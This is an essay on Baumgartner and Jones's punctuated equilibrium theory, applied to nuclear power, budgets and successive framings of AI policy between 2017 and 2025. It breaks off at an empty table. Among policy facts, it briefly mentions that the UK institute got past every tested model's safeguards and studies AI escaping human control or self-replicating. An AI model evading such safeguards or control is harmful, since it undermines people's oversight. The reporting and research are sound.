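# Baumgartner and Jones's theory of policy monopolies and the changing framing of AI policy

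## Baumgartner and Jones's theory of policy change

Punctuated equilibrium theory holds that public policy goes through long periods of stability and small adjustments, interrupted by short bursts of large change. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied it to civilian nuclear power in a 1991 journal article, "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems", and to a wider set of issues in a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They borrowed the name from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued that species stay nearly the same for long periods and then change fast. Scholars have since applied the theory to budgeting, to European and Canadian politics and, more recently, to AI policy.

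The book addresses why American policy is usually stable but sometimes changes abruptly. The separation of powers, the federal system and the overlapping remits of congressional committees all make change hard. Political scientists who studied particular programmes found small circles of officials and lobbyists among whom little changed from year to year, while those who studied how issues come to public notice found upheaval. Both groups had good evidence. Most programmes change only at the margin in most years, but *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* points out that Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, was not a marginal adjustment when it arrived in 1965. One explanation treated stability as the rule and attributed the exceptions to outside shocks. Baumgartner and Jones wanted a single mechanism to explain both stability and upheaval, because the same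 institutions produce both.

### How a monopoly holds and how it breaks

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) builds its account of policy change on Herbert Simon's view that people and organisations make decisions within tight limits on what they can notice and weigh up. Congress and the president can take up one large issue at a time, or a few at most. Policy subsystems handle the rest. Each subsystem consists of the officials, legislators, interest groups and experts who work on one issue, mostly out of public view. Thousands of subsystems work in parallel, so the government can deal with thousands of issues at once. Members of a subsystem bargain and adjust, so policy changes in small steps.

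Some subsystems contain rival interests, while others are dominated by a single interest. Baumgartner and Jones call the second kind a policy monopoly. A monopoly rests partly on rules of access that keep outsiders away and partly on a policy image, the public's shared understanding of a policy, which mixes facts with emotional appeal. A framing describes an issue in a way that stresses some aspects and leaves out others, and it becomes an image once the public accepts it. The best images appeal to goals that nobody in politics can decently oppose, such as progress, economic growth or independence from foreign powers. Experts then say that the remaining questions are technical. Outsiders who accept both the goal and the experts' claim have no reason to interfere, so the people who run the programme seldom have to justify it.

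This arrangement works by negative feedback, which dampens pressure for change, much as a thermostat turns up the heat when a room gets cold. Critics' complaints go to the same officials who promote the industry and go no further.

People who lose inside a policy monopoly can promote a rival image of the issue or take it to another venue, an institution with authority to decide on it, such as a committee, agency, court or state legislature. Each move helps the other. When Americans thought of pesticides as a way to grow more food, the agriculture committees of Congress had the obvious claim to the issue. Once people associated pesticides with poisoned water and cancer, other committees had a claim too. Challengers need to interest people who had paid no attention before, but they don't need to convert their opponents. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, Cairney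 (2011) adds that the search for a friendly venue is often trial and error rather than strategy.

Congress illustrates how newcomers acquire authority. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert found in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (1993) that committees differ systematically in how they treat an issue, so which committee takes it up matters a great deal. Strict rules determine which committee may consider a bill, but the rules for hearings without a bill are much looser. In *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995), Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner argued that enterprising chairs exploit this by holding hearings on a new issue to claim jurisdiction over it later or to force a reluctant rival committee to act.

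Positive feedback can then take over, with one change making further changes larger or more likely. For example, the American tobacco settlement of the 1990s, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general tried first and those of other states copied. Public attention of this kind does not last, but while it does, the newcomers rewrite rules and set up agencies that outlast it. The issue then returns to a subsystem with different members and a different balance of power, and policy settles around a new point, possibly for decades.

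### Civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power is the book's fullest case, and it shows both the creation and the end of a policy monopoly. In the mid-1950s Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter", a phrase Baumgartner and Jones (1991) quote in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their proposal for the book. The public image of nuclear power combined peaceful use of the atom, lower bills, cleaner air and freedom from imported oil. Such enthusiasm also produces a burst of change, but one that supports the industry. Politicians created the institutions to promote nuclear power and then left the details to specialists.

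The specialists were the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) described the Joint Committee as the dominant force over the whole programme from 1947 to the mid-1970s. The committee and the commission were a very clear example of a policy monopoly, because they worked closely together and made many basic decisions in private, announcing them afterwards.

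Opposition to nuclear power grew from the late 1960s among environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists. Dissent among experts was especially damaging because the policy monopoly had used its expertise to justify being left alone. Opponents raised safety questions at the public hearings on reactor licences. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 gave them grounds to sue, and the courts applied it even to licensing decisions that the Atomic Energy Commission had already made. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. More congressional committees held hearings, and the hearings became more hostile. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to a separate body, and disbanded the Joint Committee three years later. All this happened before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which entrenched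 a negative public image of nuclear power that had already formed.

To show that the image had changed, Baumgartner and Jones needed a measure that did not depend on the policy itself. They took article titles from the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, and sorted them by whether they were favourable or unfavourable to the industry. For Congress, they used published summaries of committee hearings to record each hearing's committee and tone. Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson recall in *Studying Policy Dynamics* that the project followed nine issues over the decades after the Second World War. The later work with Talbert covered every committee hearing from 1945 to 1986 on nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and drug abuse. Cairney reports that unfavourable articles on nuclear power began to outnumber favourable ones by the 1970s, so the turn in coverage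 preceded the accident. The method is crude because a title records what an editor chose to print, not what readers believed, but anybody can repeat it for any issue that magazines cover.

Victor Gilinsky, a member of the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave a more mundane explanation for nuclear power's decline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 1980. He argued that oil prices rose, other fuel prices followed, and consumers used less electricity than the utilities had expected. The utilities then cut their forecasts and building plans, and nuclear plants were cancelled first because they tended to be the most recent orders. On this view, neither the activists nor Three Mile Island caused the decline.

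Gilinsky's account fits the fall in orders well. It does not explain why Congress broke up the commission or why judges began to question its licences. Nor does it easily explain why France, which faced the same oil prices, kept building reactors before and after the accident until they supplied more than three quarters of its electricity. France also had a single state-owned utility and gave opponents far fewer places to take their case, which is roughly what Baumgartner and Jones would expect to matter. The evidence that the American monopoly collapsed is strong, but it is much less certain how much of the industry's decline followed from the collapse, especially because delay and stricter regulation themselves make plants more expensive.

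### Crime policy and the shape of budgets

Federal crime policy shows positive feedback without a policy monopoly to destroy. Before the late 1960s, the federal government left most crime policy to the states. Then the *New York Times* ran more crime stories, a larger share of Americans named crime as the country's most important problem, and Congress held more hearings on crime and justice, all at the same time. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, the three measures again moved separately, and the issue returned to its subsystem.

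Crime was rising in those years and riots had swept many cities, and these events could by themselves explain the government's response. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge the events but give more weight to the coincidence of the three kinds of attention, and they decline to say which of the three led the others. The crime case does not support the order in Imig's (1993) summary of the model, in an early review of the book, in which images draw the media, the media rouse the public and the public moves Congress.

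A few case histories cannot show that a pattern is general, because an author may choose the ones that fit, so Jones and Baumgartner turned to budgets. With James True, they took the categories that the US Office of Management and Budget uses to sort federal spending by purpose, dropped those that were mainly financial, and kept 60. They then calculated the annual percentage change in each category, adjusted for inflation, for fiscal years 1947 to 2003. They used budget authority, the amount that Congress permits agencies to commit, because it is closer in time to Congress's decisions than agencies' actual spending is.

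If yearly changes in spending followed a normal curve, about two thirds of them would fall within one standard deviation of the average and only a few would lie far from it. The actual distribution has a much taller and thinner peak, fewer medium-sized changes, and far more extreme ones. Statisticians call this shape leptokurtic. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance; it equals 3 for a normal curve and rises as the tails get fatter. Cairney reports that 75 of the some 3,300 yearly changes in the data are increases of more than 160 per cent, whereas a normal curve would produce perhaps 15 or 20 outliers.

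If governments responded smoothly and in proportion to everything that reached them, each year's change would be the sum of many small and largely independent influences, and such sums tend towards the normal curve. In practice, limited attention and the legislative process create friction. Somebody has to notice a problem, work out what kind of problem it is and devise an answer, and then a proposal must get through committees, two chambers and the president. When pressure is below a certain level, officials reuse last year's figure with a small adjustment, which produces the tall peak. Above that level, they look at the programme afresh and respond to years of neglected pressure all at once, which produces the fat tails. Moderate changes are scarce because pressure strong enough to overcome the friction is usually strong enough to change policy a great deal.

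The same reasoning yields a better test of the theory. Friction builds up as a proposal moves through government, so changes at later stages should follow a more extreme distribution than changes at earlier ones. Changes in newspaper coverage, hearings and bill introductions do lie closer to the normal curve than changes in laws and budgets. Researchers have also found the same peak and tails in the budgets of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. Percentages exaggerate growth in small programmes, but the shape remains when changes are plotted in dollars or logarithms. The distribution supports the theory's claims about attention and friction, but it does not show why any particular jump took place. The evidence for the claims about images and venues comes from the case studies.

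### What the theory cannot do

The most common complaint is that the theory explains policy changes only after they happen. Once a policy has changed abruptly, a historian can always find a new image and a new venue in the preceding years, but nobody can use the theory to predict which policy will change next, or when. Baumgartner and colleagues largely accept this. They write that they "cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and claim only to predict how changes are distributed across the system as a whole, with very many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than chance would produce. Seismologists similarly know roughly how often large earthquakes happen but cannot predict when the next one will occur.

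That reply is fair for budgets, where there are thousands of observations, but it helps less with a single policy. One case can still count against the theory, but only weakly. The theory would fit badly if a large change took place with no contest over the image and no new institution involved, or if the new image appeared only after the decision. Baumgartner and Jones also admit that their theory has grown vaguer as it has grown more general. They consider this a small drawback, but it may be a larger one for a reader who wants to apply the theory to one case.

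In this theory, an issue must reach the national agenda before major policy change can happen, but reaching it does not guarantee change. Treating a surge of attention as a change of policy is therefore a second misreading. Opponents often weaken a reform at the point of decision. Incumbents have money and connections, and they respond with their own version of the policy image. A wider audience may also not favour the challengers. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration in Europe, which found that a group that loses in a narrow venue can lose more heavily in a broad one. It also found that when immigrants' rights organisations won in national courts, their adversaries went to the European Union and reversed part of the gain.

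### Three tests for a policy monopoly

The term "policy monopoly" is easy to use too freely, because every industry would like a monopoly over its own regulation and many have influence. Baumgartner and Jones's book gives a monopoly two defining characteristics, an institutional structure and a supporting idea. The 2006 account adds what a successful monopoly does, which makes three tests for identifying one.

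A policy monopoly needs a definable institution that is responsible for the issue and that others recognise as responsible. Lobbying power alone is not enough. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy met this condition because, for about twenty years, other politicians accepted that the two bodies were responsible for nuclear decisions.

A policy monopoly also needs a widely accepted supporting image that connects the policy to core values. If two images compete on roughly equal terms, there is no monopoly, however much each appeals to its own side.

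Lastly, the arrangement must dampen pressure for change. This is the hardest condition to judge, because a subsystem may be quiet only because nobody has challenged it yet, so the best evidence is a challenge that failed.

Many subsystems only partly meet the definition of a policy monopoly. The classic example of a complete one is the building of river works in the 1940s, when the Army Corps of Engineers, the congressional committees, local politicians and the main interest groups all wanted the same thing. Civil aviation in the late 1950s fit the definition less well, although its participants agreed on the government's role in promoting air travel. By the mid-1970s, the political scientist Hugh Heclo was describing loose "issue networks" whose members came and went and often disagreed. Baumgartner and Jones call the cases in between "incomplete policy monopolies" and consider them common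 in American politics.

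## The case that AI policy was reframed twice

A common account of AI policy divides the years from 2017 to 2025 into three periods. In the first, officials treated AI as a matter of bias, privacy and accountability. In 2023 they began to treat it as a possible cause of catastrophe, even human extinction, and by 2025 they saw it as a source of national power and a security threat. If the account is right, AI policy changed abruptly twice in about two years, each time with a new policy image and new venues.

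Most writers who describe the shift don't use a theory of agenda-setting. Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) and Fuelle and Lang's *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (2025) describe the second change and its possible causes, but neither draws on Baumgartner and Jones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, does use agenda-setting theory, but only for opinion articles in Swedish newspapers. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* (2024) starts from research on policy framing. None of them applies Baumgartner and Jones's theory to the whole sequence, so treating the two changes as two punctuations is an inference from their separate accounts.

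| Framing | Policy image | Main advocates | Venues | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, 2017–2022 | Automated decisions can discriminate and invade privacy | Academic critics, civil-rights groups, some legislators | Parliamentary committees, the White House science office, US state legislatures | Impact assessments, disclosure, voluntary principles |
| Existential safety, 2023–2024 | The most capable models could cause a catastrophe | AI researchers, safety organisations, heads of AI companies | The British prime minister's office, the White House, summits, new safety institutes | Tests of the most advanced models, reports by developers |
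| National security, 2025 | AI shifts the balance of power, and enemies can misuse it | The Trump administration, security officials, AI companies | The White House, the Senate Commerce Committee, security ministries | Fewer rules for developers, or government tests for dangerous capabilities |

### From ethics to existential safety

Early AI policy responded to harms from systems already in use. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits high-profile incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with moving policy. Its examples are the protests against an algorithm that sorted British visa applications and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Democrats in Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022 and 2023. It would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms, with the Federal Trade Commission,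 the consumer-protection agency, overseeing them. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles covered safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

British policy had the same emphasis. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of the UK's approach, describes a House of Lords committee that considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The Lords report is good evidence that one image prevailed, because the committee knew of the rival image and dismissed it. The government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, also in 2018. In Washington, the ethics framing dominated discussion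 but produced no major federal law. Congress never passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the Blueprint was not binding.

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, a British white paper proposed leaving AI to existing regulators and called it premature to act on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that chatbots like ChatGPT run on. That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three executives also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in May.

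Policy then changed quickly. In June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. He also shifted the focus of an existing government taskforce from building British capability in foundation models to safety, and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had argued that governments could slow the race to build more powerful AI. In November, eight months after the white paper, the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced systems, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

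The venue had changed as well as the image. Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar, observed at the time that the biggest developments were taking place outside the regulatory regimes the white paper relied on. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wanted the government to go further by dissolving its AI Council of outside advisers and having the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, attributes the advocates' success to timing. Politicians in 2023 knew that they did not understand AI and wanted experts to explain it, and the experts who came included warnings in their explanations. This is close to Baumgartner and Jones's point that challengers need to interest newcomers but do not have to convert their opponents. Unlike in their cases, however, the newcomers were a few heads of government rather than a roused public. Bruinsma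 and colleagues report similar preliminary findings for Sweden, where academics led the debate, politicians said little, and discussion shifted toward risk.

Other governments made similar moves. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the training and safety tests of any model more advanced than those that existed at the time, though it also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs at length. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute within days. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement. European legislators added duties for the largest general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act.

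The closest study of this first change is *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), by Sarah Cheung of the University of Edinburgh, which uses methods of policy analysis that emphasise ideas. It finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis, in which AI appeared as a threat to the public interest of humanity as a whole. No accident had happened, so the British government was reorganising itself around a forecast, whereas opponents of nuclear power could point to existing reactors. Cheung concludes that the power to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power. An earlier essay by Cheung, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), suggests why control of the forecast would be useful. It points out that "the public" and its "interests" are hard to define, and that this vagueness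 can help legitimate particular uses of a technology.

Two other studies make the change look smaller. Ulnicane examined the Bletchley summit together with early work on generative AI by the G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD, and found that governments mostly presented the problem as one of risk management, with little role for the public. Talk of extinction got the subject onto their agenda, but the resulting policies were technical and narrow. Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, describe nearly a decade of British AI policy as "hyperactive incrementalism", which is almost the opposite of a punctuation. Their description fits legislation, since Sunak said before the summit that the UK would not "rush to regulate", and it did not. The change in 2023 was to an institution and its remit. This is consistent with the two-step account, because in Baumgartner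 and Jones's theory a short burst of attention matters mainly for the institutions it leaves behind.

### From existential safety to national security

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed a replacement committed to American dominance in AI. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance addressed the Paris AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and promoting growth that benefits workers. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign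 the summit's declaration. On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and one of its new duties was to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Congress had changed its tone too. The free-market R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), written by a witness at several hearings, compares two sessions. In May 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee discussed licences, audits and a new regulator, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", at which Altman said that a requirement for prior approval would be "disastrous". The institute concludes that the race with China had become the dominant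 concern. But different committees held the two hearings, the first under a Democratic majority and the second under a Republican one. Jones and colleagues found that committees differ consistently in how they treat an issue, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of committee. In their theory, though, the move from one committee to another is part of the change, so it does not undermine the evidence.

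The G7 gives a cleaner comparison because the forum stayed the same. In 2018 its leaders promised to encourage industry to deal with accountability, bias and misuse. In their 2023 code of conduct, they asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. According to Kraus, the word "safety" does not appear in their June 2025 statement on AI. The first two documents fit the account very well, but the 2025 statement supports only half of the second step. The leaders dropped safety but replaced it with prosperity and adoption, and they worried mainly about electricity supply and about people being excluded because they lack access to AI. Vance's four priorities raise the same difficulty, since most of them concern business.

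Supporters of the account can answer that in 2025 economic and military strength were parts of a single argument. Trump's replacement order cited competitiveness and national security together, and the US AI Action Plan was released in July 2025 at an event called "Winning the AI Race". The plan had a section on removing red tape. It also directly challenged the ethics framing by recommending that references to misinformation, climate change and diversity be deleted from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

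But the national-security framing predates 2025. A commission created by Congress warned in 2021 that America was unprepared to "defend or compete in the AI era", and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The best reply is that the framing was extended to the models themselves in 2025. Before then, it had guided policy on chips and military procurement, while other officials handled the models under a different framing.

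### Two arguments from national security

The national-security framing contains two arguments that lead to different policies. The first is that if AI will decide which state is strongest, and China is close behind the US, then rules that delay American AI development are dangerous. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both companies and calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". This reasoning supported the revocation of Biden's order and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate struck out. But it also supports export controls, which restrict what American chip companies may sell.

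The other argument starts from the harm a model could do if someone misused it or no one controlled it. If a model can help an attacker make a pathogen or break into a power grid, the government needs to know before the attacker does, so officials should examine models. Kyle made this case three days after Vance's speech, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He reported that the institute had evaded the safeguards of every model it tested, and he instructed it to test models from any country, open or closed. He said the institute would also study how AI could undermine human control, and he called the loss of such control "catastrophic". But he also promised that testing would not be a barrier to market access, so the British version of the argument supports government review but gives the reviewer no power to keep a model off the market.

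Some writers argue that security requires much more than that. Abiri accepts the aim of national advantage but denies that deregulation serves it. The argument for speed needs three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down a great deal, and that going faster makes the country safer on balance. On the first, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up lasting safeguards for a short advantage. An advocate of speed could reply that a rival only two per cent behind is a reason to hurry. Abiri's objection to the third assumption is harder to answer by appealing to competition, because a model that helps people make biological weapons also endangers the country that built it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that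 defence systems and power plants work because engineers held them to strict safety standards, so dismissing safety as hand-wringing weakens the things that security depends on.

The American Action Plan contains both arguments. Besides cutting rules, it directs the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks. Like freedom from imported oil in the nuclear case, national security is a goal that nobody can decently oppose. But the nuclear image protected a single policy, whereas people who want fewer AI rules and people who want more can both appeal to national security. We therefore can't infer which policy followed from the fact that this image prevailed.

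The vocabulary makes this ambiguity easy to miss. In the 2025 commentary *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, explains that "safety" in English means protection from harm in general, while "security" usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from 2023 to 2025 using securitisation theory, which studies how officials turn an issue into a threat that justifies urgent measures. They looked for words that appeared within fifteen words of each other more often than chance would predict. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "robustness" in American texts and "health" in European ones. In Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability". Governments can therefore sign the same declaration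 on safety while regulating rather different things.

### The change of president

A simpler explanation for the events of 2025 is that Americans had elected a different president. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office. This required no contest in Congress over the image of AI. Some Republicans already regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz accused one non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". On this view, the new administration reversed Biden's AI policy, along with many of his other policies, because they were his.

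The explanation fits the date of the American turn well, but Kraus shows that it cannot account for France. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Only eighteen months earlier, France had proposed bringing such models under the Act. In between, the French AI company Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could kill it. So governments could retreat from safety without prompting from Trump. But the French motive looks industrial, which gives little support to the idea that a national-security image was responsible for the retreat.

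Timing does not help distinguish the explanations in the American case, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration and alarmed investors and politicians within a week. The Democrats' behaviour is somewhat more useful. If the president were all that had changed, the party that wrote the old policy should have defended it. Leicht found that Democrats hardly objected to Vance's speech and made little effort to protect the American institute. Leicht thinks this was because safety never became a priority for the party, but it could equally mean that its members had accepted the new image.

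British policy is often the main evidence that the turn did not depend on an American election. Britain changed government in July 2024, but that change makes the later renaming harder to explain by party. The Conservatives had avoided binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models, and Labour had promised it. Labour then kept the AI Safety Institute's old name for seven months, and the government did not change again before Kyle's speech in Munich.

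The renaming would be strong evidence against the change-of-president explanation if Britain had acted independently, but that is doubtful. Kyle announced it three days after Vance spoke in Paris. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, judged that Britain was aligning itself with Trump, and Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported the change similarly. Ritchie and colleagues say only that the new name perhaps reflected a wish to match the language of allies. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government denied that its refusal to sign the Paris declaration was related to American policy. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better described what the team had always done.

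That last claim is only partly true. As Meyer points out, Sunak had also given the institute a remit to study societal harms, and the institute had invited grant applications on them. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the renaming, now ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, the subjects the Trump administration objected to most. Labour also had its own reasons to seek American approval. It had made economic growth its first aim and had commissioned a plan for AI-led growth before the American election. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing American investment may have delayed Labour's promised bill.

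Still, Britain copied only part of American policy. Meyer and the Center for AI Policy both took the renaming to mean that the institute would stop studying models that malfunction or escape control, but ministers kept that work, according to Kyle's speech and the later statement to Parliament. Within days of Vance's speech, ministers dropped the word "safety" and the institute's work on ethics, but they kept the tests that Sunak had set up in response to warnings of extinction.

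## Whether new framings pushed out the old ones

The common account implies that each framing of AI displaced the one before it, meaning that the older framing lost attention or authority because the newer one gained it. Framings can also accumulate, with the older ones keeping their attention and authority when a new one arrives. Baumgartner and Jones's theory allows for both. A new alarm about AI may push an older one off a crowded national agenda, but one subsystem can deal with biased hiring software while another tests models for dangerous capabilities.

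Whether new framings pushed out the old ones may also differ among voters, officials, legislators and companies. Voters can keep worrying about discrimination after officials stop acting on it, and a company can avoid a word that legislators use every day. Evidence about public concern is therefore of little use for determining who has authority, and vice versa.

### The distraction argument

In 2023 several prominent critics warned that fears of existential risk were displacing older concerns about AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said in June that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, called the "sci-fi narrative" a distraction from areas where people could start work immediately. In the same month, the journal *Nature* ran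 an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

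Some legislators agreed. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the reasoning behind these warnings, which is that talent, funding and attention are finite, so devoting them to improbable catastrophes leaves less for harms that marginalised people already suffer. On this reasoning, those people must wait for justice until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks.

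Finite attention does not by itself cause new framings of AI to push out old ones. Concern about extinction could draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or it could bring in newcomers who then learn about bias as well. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* takes roughly this view and argues that one should generally assume claims of distraction are false.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps. Their claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, for example, supports their conclusion only if hype increased, the talk caused the increase, and the increase took something away from work on present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Nearly all the evidence from 2023 has the same problem. Every kind of interest in AI was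 rising, so a rise in concern about ethics does not show that talk of extinction helped it.

### Counts and shares

Growth in the total number of messages also makes it easy to think that new framings have replaced an old one when they have only been added to it. Suppose legislators post 100 messages about AI in one year, 40 of them about ethics, and 300 the next year, 60 of them about ethics. The number of ethics messages has risen by half, while their share has fallen from 40 per cent to 20 per cent.

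Both figures are correct, but they matter to different people. The share matters to a minister who reads ten messages a day, because half as many of them will be about ethics as before. An official who works only on discrimination would care more about the count, since a higher count means more material and more allies than a year ago. A falling share is weak evidence of displacement unless the framings compete for something fixed, such as a minister's time, a hearing calendar or a budget.

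Shares can also mislead when one message can express two framings. For example, a post that urges Congress to beat China with trustworthy AI counts under both competition and ethics. The shares can then total more than 100 per cent, and one framing's share can rise without any other falling.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not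 in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing the 69 hypotheses they had registered across the three experiments, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment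 did not reproduce it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought that the two would matter about equally.

Reading five headlines once is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage. Participants can also rate both risks nine out of ten, whereas a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. Hoes was similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

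Online activity in 2023 suggests the same thing. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after that spring's wave of extinction coverage than between ChatGPT's release and the wave. Well-known critics of AI's present harms, including Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. With general interest in AI held constant, more searches about extinction were associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, somewhat fewer for copyright, and little change for most other topics. This adjustment assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe, so these figures rule out a collapse of interest in ethics but not a modest decline.

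### Policymakers' attention

The most detailed measurements of Congress predate the supposed first change. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) covers public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, posts about AI by members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff sorted them by framing using keyword lists. For instance, "bias" or "privacy" marked the ethics framing, "invest" or "economy" an innovation framing, and "China" or "arms race" a competition framing. A message could count under more than one framing.

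| Source, 2017–2019 | All AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
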